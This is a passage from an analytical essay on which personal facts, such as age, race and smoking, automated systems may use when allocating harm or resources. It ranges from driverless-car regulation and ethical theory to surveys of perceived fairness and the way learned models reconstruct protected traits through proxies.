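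Harris seems right about that, given the findings on status. If popularity were enough to justify sparing the young, it would also justify running over homeless people. The case for considering age needs a reason that does not apply to status, such as the fair innings argument from the triage debate. The survey cannot show whether visitors had this argument in mind. It is better evidence about which restrictions will need explaining than about which are right.

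### Rare dilemmas and everyday risks

Many engineers think such dilemmas almost never happen. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's driverless car project, said that the team had yet to encounter one and that the answer was almost always to "slam on the brakes". Braking in a straight line usually slows the car the most and is more predictable than swerving. A car that detects two people too late to stop is also unlikely to be able to estimate their ages reliably. If it could predict with confidence that it would hit one of them, it could often have slowed down earlier.

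This is a good argument against designing cars around dilemmas, but the question of who bears the risk remains, because cars distribute small risks all the time. The transport researcher Noah Goodall uses lane position as an example. A car that passes a cyclist while a truck approaches can leave more room on one side only by leaving less on the other. If a fleet passed cyclists a billion times a year, and driving slightly closer raised a cyclist's risk of death from one to two in 100 million per pass, ten more cyclists would die each year on average.

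The same calculation of probability and severity can guide these routine choices, so age can affect them in the same way. The EU ban may not cover them. The phrase "risk to human life" is broad enough to include a close pass, but the ban appears among the emergency requirements, which suggests that it applies only when a crash is imminent. If so, it does not cover most of the risk that driverless cars distribute.

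The EU's general safety standard doesn't fill this gap, because it only requires that the overall risk to occupants and other road users be no higher than with comparable human-driven vehicles. The regulation offers, as a guide, a figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. A manufacturer could meet that figure while shifting some of the risk from passengers to pedestrians, or from adults to children.

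### What regulators ask manufacturers to show

The EU has given manufacturers little help with the ban. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) to help manufacturers and approval authorities apply the regulation consistently. It gives detailed advice on simulation and safety targets, but explicitly offers no guidance on the emergency requirements or on five other parts of the regulation, including ordinary driving. A manufacturer therefore has to decide for itself whether a severity model may include age, and persuade an approval authority that it decided correctly.

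Accident records may not show how a driverless car's planning software selected a maneuver. Under the European Commission's regulation, the car must record when an emergency maneuver starts and ends, where it happened and which software was running. It does not have to record the maneuvers the planning software rejected or the severity of harm the software assigned to each person.

On June 24, 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted two texts on automated driving, which require cars to drive at least as safely as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a technical regulation that countries such as the United States can adapt for their own law. It requires the car to aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid, according to the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, *A New Global Milestone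 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The firm mentions no ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, though a short summary might omit one. On its own, a duty to reduce severity would give developers a reason to include age in their estimates.

The other text, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives those countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month. Guidance on both texts is still a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

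According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and monitoring after sale than on tests with fixed pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could use it to explain how the planner estimates severity and why, which a crash test cannot show. But a manufacturer may have little reason to discuss personal characteristics unless the rules or guidance call for it.

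The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft safety principles for authorizing driverless vehicles, none of which forbids weighing people by personal characteristics. Under principle 6, vehicles should minimize risk to everyone while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under principle 7, they should interact safely with the people most at risk in a collision, including children, older adults and disabled people. A British car could therefore use age to give an older pedestrian more room, which principle 7 seems to encourage.

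Principle 6 works as an outcome rule, so it covers routine driving as well as emergencies, and it would apply to a car that endangered children only because its detector missed them. But the outcomes are hard to measure. The consultation cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, that reports 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than with human drivers and 82% fewer for cyclists. Those figures are broken down by how people travel. To find out whether wheelchair users or children bear more of the remaining risk, regulators would need to know who the victims were, and there may be too few victims to tell. The government expects early British fleets to be too small to show with statistical confidence whether they meet a numerical safety target, and a rise in risk for a small group would be even harder to detect.

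Newer driving systems also make input restrictions difficult to check. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN's working group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to move. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of its paper, Japan warned that investigators have limited insight into how such a model reaches its decisions and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. An end-to-end model may have no separate severity estimate from which developers could remove age, so an authority would have to test its behavior or examine its internal workings. The EU ban also fits such a model poorly, because it forbids a system to "provide for" a weighting, which suits a formula that someone wrote. If a model learned from human drivers who swerve more readily for a child than for an old man, it might do the same even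 though no developer had provided for it.

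## What makes a fact the wrong one to use

The lists of forbidden facts in law and medicine differ. American lenders may ask how many dependents an applicant has, because children cost money, but critics of Seattle's dialysis committee objected when it weighed such facts in choosing between patients. Under the American Medical Association's code, doctors should not count smoking against a patient, yet the Affordable Care Act lets health insurers charge smokers up to 50% more. The European Union's directive on racial discrimination covers ethnic origin but expressly excludes nationality.

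If one principle lay behind these lists, it should explain why they differ. People have proposed at least seven reasons for ruling out a fact. The table applies each reason to eight disputed facts (age, sex, disability, smoking, vaccination, dependents, criminal record and nationality) when a hospital is choosing which Covid patient gets its last ventilator.

| Reason for ruling a fact out | What it would rule out | What it would allow |
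|---|---|---|
| The fact does not help predict who will survive | Dependents, criminal record, nationality | Age, sex, smoking, vaccination, some disabilities |
| The patient did not choose it | Age, sex, most disabilities, nationality at birth | Smoking, vaccination, dependents, criminal record |
| Using it ranks the worth of patients' lives | Any of the eight, if the hospital used it that way | Any of the eight, if the hospital used it only to predict survival |
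| It marks a group with a history of subordination | Sex, disability, some nationalities | Age, smoking, vaccination, dependents, probably criminal record |
| The hospital breached the patient's privacy to get it | Any of the eight, if the hospital got it that way | Facts that are visible or that the patient disclosed |
| It is a precaution that leaves the patient worse off | Vaccination and not smoking, if they counted against her | The other six |
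| Using it makes a disadvantage worse over time | Any fact that lowers a group's priority, if the hospital then learns from who died | Facts with no such effect |

Relevance, choice and subordination each produce a different list of forbidden facts. The other four reasons are objections to ways of using or obtaining a fact, so they do not produce a fixed list.

### Relevance and Kamm's sore throat

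A fact is irrelevant to a harm if learning it would not change a well-informed estimate of how likely or how severe the harm is. That depends on what else the decision-maker knows. Men died of Covid more often than women, but a patient's sex might add little to a doctor's estimate once the doctor knew the state of the patient's heart and lungs.

Irrelevance is a poor test of which facts to ban. Few people object to banning irrelevant facts, since doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. But race predicts life expectancy, as the Supreme Court noted in *Manhart*, so the test would let insurers use it, which is hardly acceptable. The test would also rule out choosing by lottery, since a lottery number doesn't predict survival. Yet a lottery is a respectable way to choose between patients with equal chances.

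Some writers use "relevant" in a moral sense. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, imagines a driverless car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. He cites the ethics code of the engineers' association IEEE, which forbids discrimination by age, and argues that age is relevant to casting a child's part in a film but apparently not to this choice. He may be right, but people who would save the girl think the years she would lose are highly relevant, so calling age irrelevant only restates the disagreement.

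Whether age is relevant depends largely on what counts as the harm. If death is the same harm for everyone, age matters only through its effect on survival. If the harm is the years a person loses, age helps to measure it. But Campbell (2019) points out in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death* that counting lost years makes the death of a healthy newborn worse than that of a healthy young adult. Many people who would save a 25-year-old before an 80-year-old would not save a newborn before the 25-year-old.

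The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that some real benefits should not count. Suppose A and B will both die without a serum, there is only enough for one of them, and saving A would also let doctors cure C's sore throat. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Rationing, Irrelevant Utilities, and Inter vs. Intrapersonal Distribution* (2012), Kamm thinks it would be unjust to choose A for that reason, and that the doctors should hold a lottery. Choosing A outright would deny B an even chance of living, and a sore throat is too small a reason to do that. Her answer would be the same if saving A let doctors cure a million sore throats, but it might change if it let them save C's leg.

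Kamm's argument also applies to allocating harm. Martín Farrell describes her example of a train that will kill either Juan or Pedro, and will also destroy a bed of flowers that many people enjoy if it kills Pedro. Steering it toward Juan would do the most good overall, but Kamm thinks the flowers should not be the reason he dies. If a driverless car added up expected harms and included property damage, it would choose Juan because of the flowers, since even slight damage breaks a tie. A developer who agreed with Kamm would make the car ignore property damage whenever someone's life was at risk.

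Dependents are a harder case for this argument. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out a rule under which a person's claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she is to begin with. A child who loses a parent suffers far more than someone with a sore throat, so the rule might let a patient's children count.

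*Are There Irrelevant Utilities?* (Kamm, 1998) also distinguishes direct from indirect need for aid. A hospital could use this distinction to ignore the fact that a patient has children, since the children don't need the ventilator themselves. But many pandemic plans give health workers priority for the sake of the people they would treat after recovering, and those people don't need the ventilator either. A hospital following such a plan would have to explain why it counts future patients but not children, perhaps because the future patients' lives are also at stake.

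### Choice and responsibility

Many people think nobody should lose out because of something they could not help. Luck egalitarianism turns this thought into a theory of justice. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (Arneson, 2000) explains that, on this theory, justice should remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Inequalities may remain if they come from voluntary choices or faulty conduct. The theory therefore rules out using facts people did not choose and gives decision-makers a reason to consider those they did.

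Suppose two Covid patients have equal chances of survival, and one refused a free vaccine that would probably have kept her out of the hospital. If the hospital tosses a coin to choose between them, the vaccinated patient bears half the risk that the other patient's refusal created. A luck egalitarian can argue that the patient who refused should bear all of that risk.

Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of luck egalitarianism, coined the name in 1999, according to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2025). She described an uninsured driver who negligently makes an illegal turn and is badly hurt in the accident he causes. If people have a claim to help only when their bad luck is not their fault, nobody owes him treatment, and he may die because of one careless turn. Anderson also objected that people who give up paid work to care for dependents would count as having chosen to be poor.

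Her objection is strongest when there is enough help for everyone. But if a hospital has one ventilator for two patients, one must go without, and the vaccinated patient may reasonably ask why it should be her. Yet to count responsibility fairly, doctors would have to find out why the other patient refused the vaccine. She may have been indifferent to the risk, believed false reports about the vaccine or feared losing a day's pay. Doctors would have to ask similar questions about smokers, since most started as teenagers and nicotine is addictive. They cannot do this in an emergency, and even if they could, death would be out of proportion to the fault.

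A surcharge on health insurance is less drastic because the smoker pays more but still gets treatment. That is a plausible reason for the law to let insurers consider smoking even though doctors should not. Vaccination can also matter for reasons unrelated to blame. Some American transplant centers required candidates to be vaccinated against Covid because the drugs that prevent organ rejection also weaken the immune system.

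Whether people chose a trait is a poor general test for whether an AI should be forbidden to use it. A ban on all unchosen facts would prevent doctors from considering most weak hearts and damaged lungs. It would also leave religion unprotected to the extent that people choose it, even though discrimination law protects it almost everywhere. Nationality falls in between, because nobody chooses where they are born but some people can later change their citizenship.

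Anderson's alternative is closer to an input restriction. In a reply to critics published by the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, she describes equality as a limit on the reasons that may guide a government's decisions. Those reasons must express equal respect for everyone.

### Worth, subordination and privacy

Equal respect rules out treating one person's life as worth more than another's. This helps to explain why the law treats dependents differently in lending and in hospital care. A lender who counts children as an expense is estimating whether the applicant can repay, while a hospital that favors parents may be judging that their lives are worth more. A hospital might defend putting citizens first without making that judgment, by arguing that their taxes paid for its beds. But foreign residents pay taxes too, so citizenship is a poor measure of who paid.

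However, a ban on ranking people's worth does not cover an insurer who uses race only to predict claims, unless using race is disrespectful whatever the purpose. The ban is also hard to apply to a learned model, which does not rank people by worth.

Subordination explains the bans on race and disability better. It also explains why a hospital may consider a patient's disability to correct a misleading score in the patient's favor, since doing so does not add to disabled people's disadvantage. But it cannot explain why European law stops car insurers from charging young men more than young women, or why American health insurers may not use genetic test results. Age fits poorly too, because most people eventually belong to every age group. Criminal records are a borderline case. People with convictions face many barriers, and biased policing can lead to more convictions in a disadvantaged racial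 group, but a conviction may also be good evidence of risk.

Privacy concerns how a decision-maker learned a fact. American courts often exclude evidence that the police obtained through an illegal search, even if it is accurate. Similarly, an employer who secretly bought a worker's medical records should not use what they reveal about a disability. Permission to know a fact may also cover only one purpose. For example, a patient who tells her doctor that she smokes has not agreed to let her insurer know.

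This reason doesn't rule out using visible traits such as sex and, usually, race. It can also forbid too much. If a hospital improperly obtained a patient's records and learned that a drug would kill her, it still shouldn't give her the drug.

### Lin's helmet argument

Some facts seem wrong to use because they are to a person's credit. Lin imagines a driverless car that is about to crash and can swerve into either of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The choice makes little difference to the people in the car, but the rider without a helmet would probably die if hit. A car programmed to minimize harm would therefore hit the rider with the helmet, penalizing her for a responsible decision.

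Lin adds that some riders might stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets. Similarly, if cars were programmed to hit sturdier vehicles because the occupants of those vehicles were more likely to survive, some buyers might avoid brands known for safety, such as Volvo.

One reply is that the car should hit the rider without a helmet, because he was reckless and deserves it more. Lin answers that this goes beyond minimizing harm and appeals to justice, which is his point. The reply also has the same problem as refusing to treat Anderson's driver, because death is too severe a penalty for riding without a helmet.

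Ignoring the helmets leads to more deaths, though. Suppose the crash would kill 30% of riders with helmets and 60% of those without. Always hitting the helmeted rider leads to 0.30 expected deaths per crash, while choosing at random leads to 0.45, or about one more death in every seven crashes. Lin finds it troubling to leave such a choice to chance without weighing the reasons on either side. But Open Roboethics' *Results: Random chance over informed decision* reports that readers of a robot ethics website preferred chance to an informed decision.

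The incentive argument is weaker than the fairness argument. A rider who left her helmet at home would lose its protection in every ordinary crash to gain an advantage in a dilemma she will probably never face. The incentive to ride without a helmet would be stronger if driverless cars also passed helmeted cyclists more closely, because riders would notice that every day.

A general ban on letting precautions count against people would forbid too much. Emergency departments treat the sickest patients first, so someone whose vaccination has kept her illness mild waits longer than an unvaccinated patient who is struggling to breathe. That seems acceptable, probably because the vaccinated patient only has to wait, whereas the car would injure the helmeted rider and might kill her. The ban would also still allow an AI to use race, sex or age, since none of them is a precaution.

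### Disadvantages that grow over time

Using a fact against people can also make it true of more people. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants how many of their friends have been arrested. If courts imprison people for longer because their friends have records, more people will have friends with records, and they will look riskier too. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) gives this example of a vicious cycle. A person's own criminal record can have a similar effect if employers refuse to hire her because of it and she returns to crime for money.

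Applying this reason requires evidence about effects over many years, which decision-makers rarely have. A surcharge might persuade some smokers to quit, or it might leave them without the insurance that would have paid for help quitting. Using sex or age can deepen a disadvantage, even though it cannot change how many people are female or old. For instance, employers might refuse to train older workers and then find that they lack skills.

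A time limit may work better than a ban for facts such as past loan defaults. American credit bureaus must remove most negative entries from a person's report after seven years. Lenders can use recent defaults, which help them predict repayment, without holding one bad year against a borrower for life.

### What people think is fair to use

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested several of these reasons on 576 Americans. Of these, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and 380 came from a panel chosen to resemble the population. The researchers told everyone that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a computer program to help with bail decisions. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire.

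In the Mechanical Turk group, 95% thought it fair to use a defendant's current charges, and 94% thought it fair to use her own criminal history. Support was 68% for substance abuse, 30% for the safety of her neighborhood, 26% for the criminal records of her family and friends, and 21% for her education and behavior at school. A majority rated five of the ten facts unfair to use, although none of the ten is a protected characteristic.

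Respondents also rated each fact on eight properties, including relevance, privacy and whether a person could change it by choice. For each extra point they gave a fact for relevance, the odds that they called it fair to use were 2.47 times as high. The odds were 1.29 times as high for each point on whether the fact caused the outcome, 1.27 times for reliability and 1.18 times for choice. Respondents were less likely to call a fact fair if they thought it private or likely to cause a vicious cycle. Each extra point for privacy went with odds 0.95 times as high, and each point for a vicious cycle with odds 0.84 times as high. Whether the fact resulted from membership in a protected group, or could harm such groups, made no significant difference.

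The survey did not ask about race or sex directly, so that last result does not show that people care little about discrimination. It also has little bearing on Lin's argument, since none of the ten facts was a precaution. The researchers could predict about 87% of the fairness ratings from the ratings of the eight properties. They concluded that people mostly reasoned the same way but disagreed about the properties, such as whether having friends with criminal records causes someone to offend.

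*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) repeated the study with 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers and added five settings: child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. A statistical model fitted to the answers in one setting predicted the fairness ratings in the others with about 80% accuracy. Relevance alone usually predicted these ratings better than the other seven properties combined.

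But some people may have called a fact "relevant" because they thought it fair, so Albach ran another survey that asked whether the fact would make decisions more accurate. Predictions became somewhat worse in most settings, which suggests that some respondents had indeed confused relevance with fairness. Accuracy was still usually the best single predictor, though not for hospital care among respondents who were not white, or for insurance among those who were not men.

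Other surveys did ask about protected characteristics. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) found that 329 Americans, on average, considered it unfair to use age, gender or race in bail decisions. Very conservative respondents gave facts fairness ratings about one point higher than very liberal respondents did, but people across the political spectrum ranked the facts in nearly the same order. Respondents who had attended a bail hearing objected more than others to using juvenile records.

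*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) asked 234 American graduates which facts a model should use to predict reoffending. Of these, 91.5% supported using criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. Participants also judged pairs of defendants who had similar records but whom a model had rated differently, one high-risk and the other low-risk. Of the 66 written comments that mentioned age, 62% used it to defend the different ratings, but none of the 13 that mentioned race used race that way.

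Choice cannot explain that order, because people don't choose their age any more than their race. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) supports this, reporting that people thought it less fair to use race and political affiliation than age and health, although political affiliation is the most obviously chosen of the four.

### Why the lists differ

In *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch proposes a single formal test instead of a ban on using certain facts. A computational procedure passes, and so does not discriminate, if its predictions are equally reliable for every demographic group. Hinsch leaves the question of who should bear which burdens to distributive justice. But someone still has to decide which groups to compare. A regulator who checks reliability for women and men, but not for smokers and non-smokers, needs a reason for treating the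 two comparisons differently.

None of the seven reasons can determine the lists by itself, so legislators have to write a separate list for each domain. They can still apply the same reasons everywhere, as Albach's respondents largely seem to have done. The lists then differ because the same fact predicts different things in different settings, and because losing money is not as bad as losing a ventilator. Race is on nearly every list because there are many reasons not to use it. People do not choose it, it marks groups with a long history of subordination, and using it can deepen their disadvantage. The main reason not to use age is that people do not choose it, and a large gain in accuracy can more easily outweigh that.

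The reason for banning a fact also affects what to do about its proxies. If a hospital excludes nationality only because it does not help predict survival, proxies for it are not a problem, since reconstructing nationality would not improve a model's survival predictions. If a court excludes race from bail decisions because using it adds to a group's disadvantage, a model that relies on neighborhood may do the same damage.

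## How a learned system recovers a fact it was not given

A lender who worries that neighborhood stands in for race can delete the neighborhood column along with the race column. The remaining columns may still contain much of the same information, even if none of them looks like a proxy.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose half of a bank's applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and the bank deletes the column that records the group. It keeps yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone rents or has a car loan. For each fact, the answer is yes for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a weak correlation of 0.2. A guess at an applicant's group based on one answer would be right 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

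Guessing from many answers works much better. If the bank keeps 25 such facts, and they are unrelated to one another within each group, guessing A whenever most answers are yes is right about 85% of the time. With 101 facts, it is right about 98% of the time. Real facts overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but lenders can have a great many of them. Gillis mentions a car-loan company that uses 2,700. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, because the remaining data contain many partial copies of the deleted fact.

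A model will use these fragments if they improve its predictions. If group A defaults more often than group B, even among people with similar finances, each yes is slight evidence of default because it is slight evidence of belonging to group A. Training therefore gives each yes a small extra weight, and the weights add up to a score that rises with the probability that the applicant is in group A. The blind insurance price was higher for sports-car drivers for the same reason.

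If group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the other facts are in the model, training does not push the model to reconstruct it. Gillis uses this point to separate two cases. Race may predict default only because it stands in for something the lender has not recorded, such as wealth. Once the lender records wealth, race becomes less useful, so better data reduce the problem. Age may itself affect default, through future income. Better data then only make age easier to reconstruct, and eventually a model that is not given age may make the same predictions as one that is.

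### Gillis's mortgage simulation

Gillis tested these ideas on records of mortgage applications in the Boston area in 1990, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had supplemented with a survey. The records include whether lenders approved each application but not whether borrowers repaid. She therefore simulated defaults, using the lenders' decisions as a guide and matching the overall default rate to published statistics. She trained a model on 2,000 applicants, using more than 40 variables for each, and applied it to 2,000 others.

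Gillis removed age from the data and tried to predict from the remaining variables whether an applicant was older than the area's median. Given one applicant from each side of the median, her model ranked the two correctly 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for marital status was 90%. Neither result depends on the simulated defaults. She considers both figures a lower limit because the records don't include shopping or online behavior, which some newer lenders use.

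She also compared two ways of predicting whether an applicant was Black. One used only the census equivalent of a zip code, the textbook proxy for race, and the other used the ordinary mortgage variables. By her account, the mortgage variables did better at almost every cut-off, so a regulator who banned only zip codes would have left the better predictor in use.

Removing more variables helped only a little. When Gillis dropped race and the ten variables most correlated with it, the gap between the median predicted risks of white and minority applicants shrank but did not close. Some of the shrinkage had nothing to do with race. The model had fewer facts to tell applicants apart, so its predictions for everyone moved closer to the average.

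Excluding race can even widen the gap in predicted default rates. Gillis gives an example in which default depends on ability, but the lender sees only whether someone went to college, and colleges discriminate against minority applicants. Suppose half of each group has high ability, and 10% of people with high ability default, compared with 30% of the rest. Of those with high ability, 80% of white people but only 40% of minority applicants went to college, and nobody else did. Both groups default at a rate of 20%. If the groups are the same size, a model that excludes race predicts 10% for people who went to college and about 24% for everyone else, which averages 18.6% for white applicants and 21.4% for minority applicants. A model that includes race would treat not going to college as weaker evidence against a minority applicant, and both averages would be 20%.

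Including race does not always help. When Gillis gave race to a variable-selecting lasso, the model used it to predict fewer defaults among white borrowers. She concludes that nobody can tell in advance whether excluding a trait will widen or narrow a gap, so regulators should measure the result. A lender would submit its finished pricing rule, and the regulator would apply it to a set of hypothetical borrowers that the lender had not seen. The regulator would then check whether similar borrowers pay similar prices and whether the rule increases disparities compared with some baseline. Regulators could not have tested mortgage brokers this way, because brokers set their prices only after meeting the customer.

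The proposal's weakness is that someone must decide which borrowers count as similar. If two people who differ only in zip code count as similar, the lender in effect may not price by zip code. Gillis's test therefore needs a list of legitimate differences, which raises much the same disagreements as a list of forbidden inputs. The test's advantage is that a regulator can apply it to a model that nobody understands. Under the CFPB's current rule, though, a finding that a lender's prices increase disparities carries little weight.

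### Race in X-rays

Doctors cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that ordinary image models could. The journal version is *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). Given chest X-rays of one Black patient and one patient of another race, the models correctly picked out the Black patient at least 95% of the time, and they did about as well on images from other hospitals. They also worked on CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks, though less accurately on some of them.

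The researchers tested the obvious explanations. Body mass index alone gave an accuracy of 52% to 55%, and the patients' diseases gave 57% to 61%. Accuracy was still 94% to 96% after the researchers removed information about bone density from the images.

In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease without giving it anyone's race. They then froze the network, removed its last layer and trained a new one to predict race from the output of the remaining layers. The new layer ranked pairs of patients of different races correctly 86% of the time. The network trained for diagnosis therefore contained information about race that nobody had supplied. They warned that if such a model misclassified all Black patients, radiologists could not detect this from the images.

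The researchers in that experiment had to train a new layer to extract race, so the result does not show that the diagnoses depended on it. Later evidence that diagnostic models rely on race is thin. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes tests in which models trained to detect a disease contained about as much racial information as a network trained on everyday photographs. If learning to diagnose had taught the models to use race as a shortcut, they should have contained more.

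The racial information may have little to do with anatomy. *RadDiff* (2026) compared the X-rays that a classifier most confidently labeled as white or Asian patients', and attributed the classifier's success largely to non-biological differences between the images. The comparison shows how the two sets of images differ, but it is weaker evidence of which differences the classifier used. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, an earlier study of heart ultrasounds, models predicted age and sex well but race much less well, and they apparently inferred race from other characteristics that vary between racial groups.

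In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model was significantly better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one racial group than in another. But each model used a single cut-off for everyone, and the rate of false alarms at that cut-off often differed by race. The difference was significant in 107 models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease, and in 54 models at the other, with a median gap of 6. A model that added a fixed amount to every Black patient's score would produce this pattern, because the order of patients within each group would not change. Other differences between the groups' images, such as more signs of unrelated illness in one group, would also produce it.

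Altering the models provides more direct evidence. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed the information about sex, race and age that a simple linear method could read from the models' internal representations of chest X-rays. The rate at which the models misclassified sick patients as healthy then differed less between age groups. This suggests that the models had been using something related to age, though the researchers removed information about all three traits together, and the improvement they emphasize is for age, not race.

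### When the model predicts the wrong thing

A model can also disadvantage a group without reconstructing the forbidden trait if its developers train it to predict the wrong outcome. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented the best-known case in *Science* in 2019. American hospitals used a commercial score to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex health needs. The score did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

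The researchers compared scores with medical records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital. At the score that automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care, so the model correctly predicted lower costs for them. The researchers estimated that removing the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

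Restricting the model's inputs cannot solve this problem. Even if the developers had removed every trace of race, patients who had received little care would still have had low predicted costs. Including race might have made matters worse by helping the model predict lower costs for Black patients. An outcome test could miss the problem too if it used costs, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The bias was visible only when scores were compared with patients' health. When the researchers retrained the model to predict a combination of cost and health, most of the disparity disappeared.

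In Obermeyer's case, the bias is in the target, the outcome that the model learns to predict. Gillis is mainly concerned with biased inputs and describes two kinds. Some accurately record an unfair situation, such as a woman's lower income after an employer discriminated against her. Others measure something badly, such as a credit score that includes mortgage payments but leaves out rent. More data, such as rent payments, can help with bad measurement. A biased target has to be replaced with a different outcome, which sometimes nobody has recorded. Lenders, for example, never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

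### When does a correlate become a forbidden proxy?

If almost every fact reveals a little about race, a ban on proxies must define a proxy. The simplest definition is any fact that correlates strongly with a protected trait. Mikella Hurley and Julius Adebayo drafted a model bill based on this definition, which Gillis quotes. The bill would stop credit scores from giving significant weight to "any data points or combinations of data points that are highly correlated" with traits such as race.

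This definition would ban zip codes wherever neighborhoods are segregated. Income also differs by race and sex, so whether a lender could use it would depend on how strong a correlation the regulator tolerated. The bill's mention of combinations is the larger difficulty. Each of the 25 weak clues above would pass alone, but the bill would seem to forbid using them together because their combination predicts the group well. Without the mention of combinations, the bill would not cover redundant encoding.

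Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, the law professors who objected to using race in training, look instead at why a fact is useful. In a 2020 article that Gillis quotes, they argue that a neutral-looking practice is proxy discrimination only if it is useful at least partly because it falls more heavily on a protected group. For a predictive model, this means that the fact helps at least partly because it stands in for the protected trait. Zip codes would meet this test if they predicted default partly because they indicate race, but not if they did so only because local house prices are falling, which is unrelated to any borrower's race.

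One way to estimate how much of a fact's weight comes from standing in for race is to train the model with and without race and see how much weight the fact loses when race is included. In Yang and Dobbie's bail example, 17 of the 71 points that a criminal record added came from standing in for race. Calling a fact a proxy if its weight comes "at least partly" from race is a strict standard. It would cover the criminal record and often income, since some of income's weight in a model trained without race may come from its correlation with race. A court would have to decide how large a share is too large. Gillis doubts that anyone can usually separate a fact's own predictive value from its role as a stand-in for race, because nobody knows the true causes of default. The estimate also depends on which other facts are in the model. If the lender added wealth, for instance, the share that seemed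 to come from race might shrink.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, offer a definition that a computer can check. They look inside the model for a step whose result closely matches the trait and also affects the decision. Let *Z* be the trait and *X* an applicant's permitted facts. Take one step, *p*₁, out of the program and call its result *U*. The rest of the program, *p*₂, turns *U* and the applicant's facts into a decision. The program makes proxy use of *Z* if some step meets both of these conditions:

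association: 1 − [*H*(*U* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *U*)] / *H*(*U*, *Z*) ≥ ε

influence: P[*p*₂(*X*, *p*₁(*X*)) ≠ *p*₂(*X*, *p*₁(*X*′))] ≥ δ

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. *H*(*Z* | *U*) is how uncertain the trait remains once the step's result is known, *H*(*U* | *Z*) is how uncertain the result remains once the trait is known, and *H*(*U*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 1 if the trait and the result determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. The influence is the chance that a decision changes when the step's result for one random person, *X*, is replaced with the result for another, *X*′. The regulator chooses the thresholds ε and δ.

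This decision tree is adapted from one of theirs. A bank serves four zip codes of equal size. Everyone in two of them is white, and everyone in the other two is Black. In each zip code, half the residents are keen to borrow.

1. Is the applicant's zip code one of the two Black ones?
2. If not, offer a loan only to people who are keen to borrow. If so, offer a loan only to people who are not.

Half of each group gets an offer, so comparing offer rates by race shows no difference, even though no Black applicant who is keen to borrow gets one. The definition detects this by measuring the association between race and the answer to the first question, and the influence of that answer on the decision. Race and the answer determine each other, so the association is 1. Replacing an applicant's answer with a random stranger's changes it half the time, and each change reverses the decision, so the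 influence is 0.5.

Now suppose the bank lends to everyone in two suburban zip codes, one white and one Black. The question "Is the zip code suburban?" has the same influence, 0.5, but its association with race is 0. The zip code has an association of 0.5 with race in both trees, because it reveals race completely but knowing someone's race still leaves two possible zip codes. If the regulator sets ε at 0.8, it forbids the first tree and allows the second, though both use zip codes. This seems better than banning zip codes outright.

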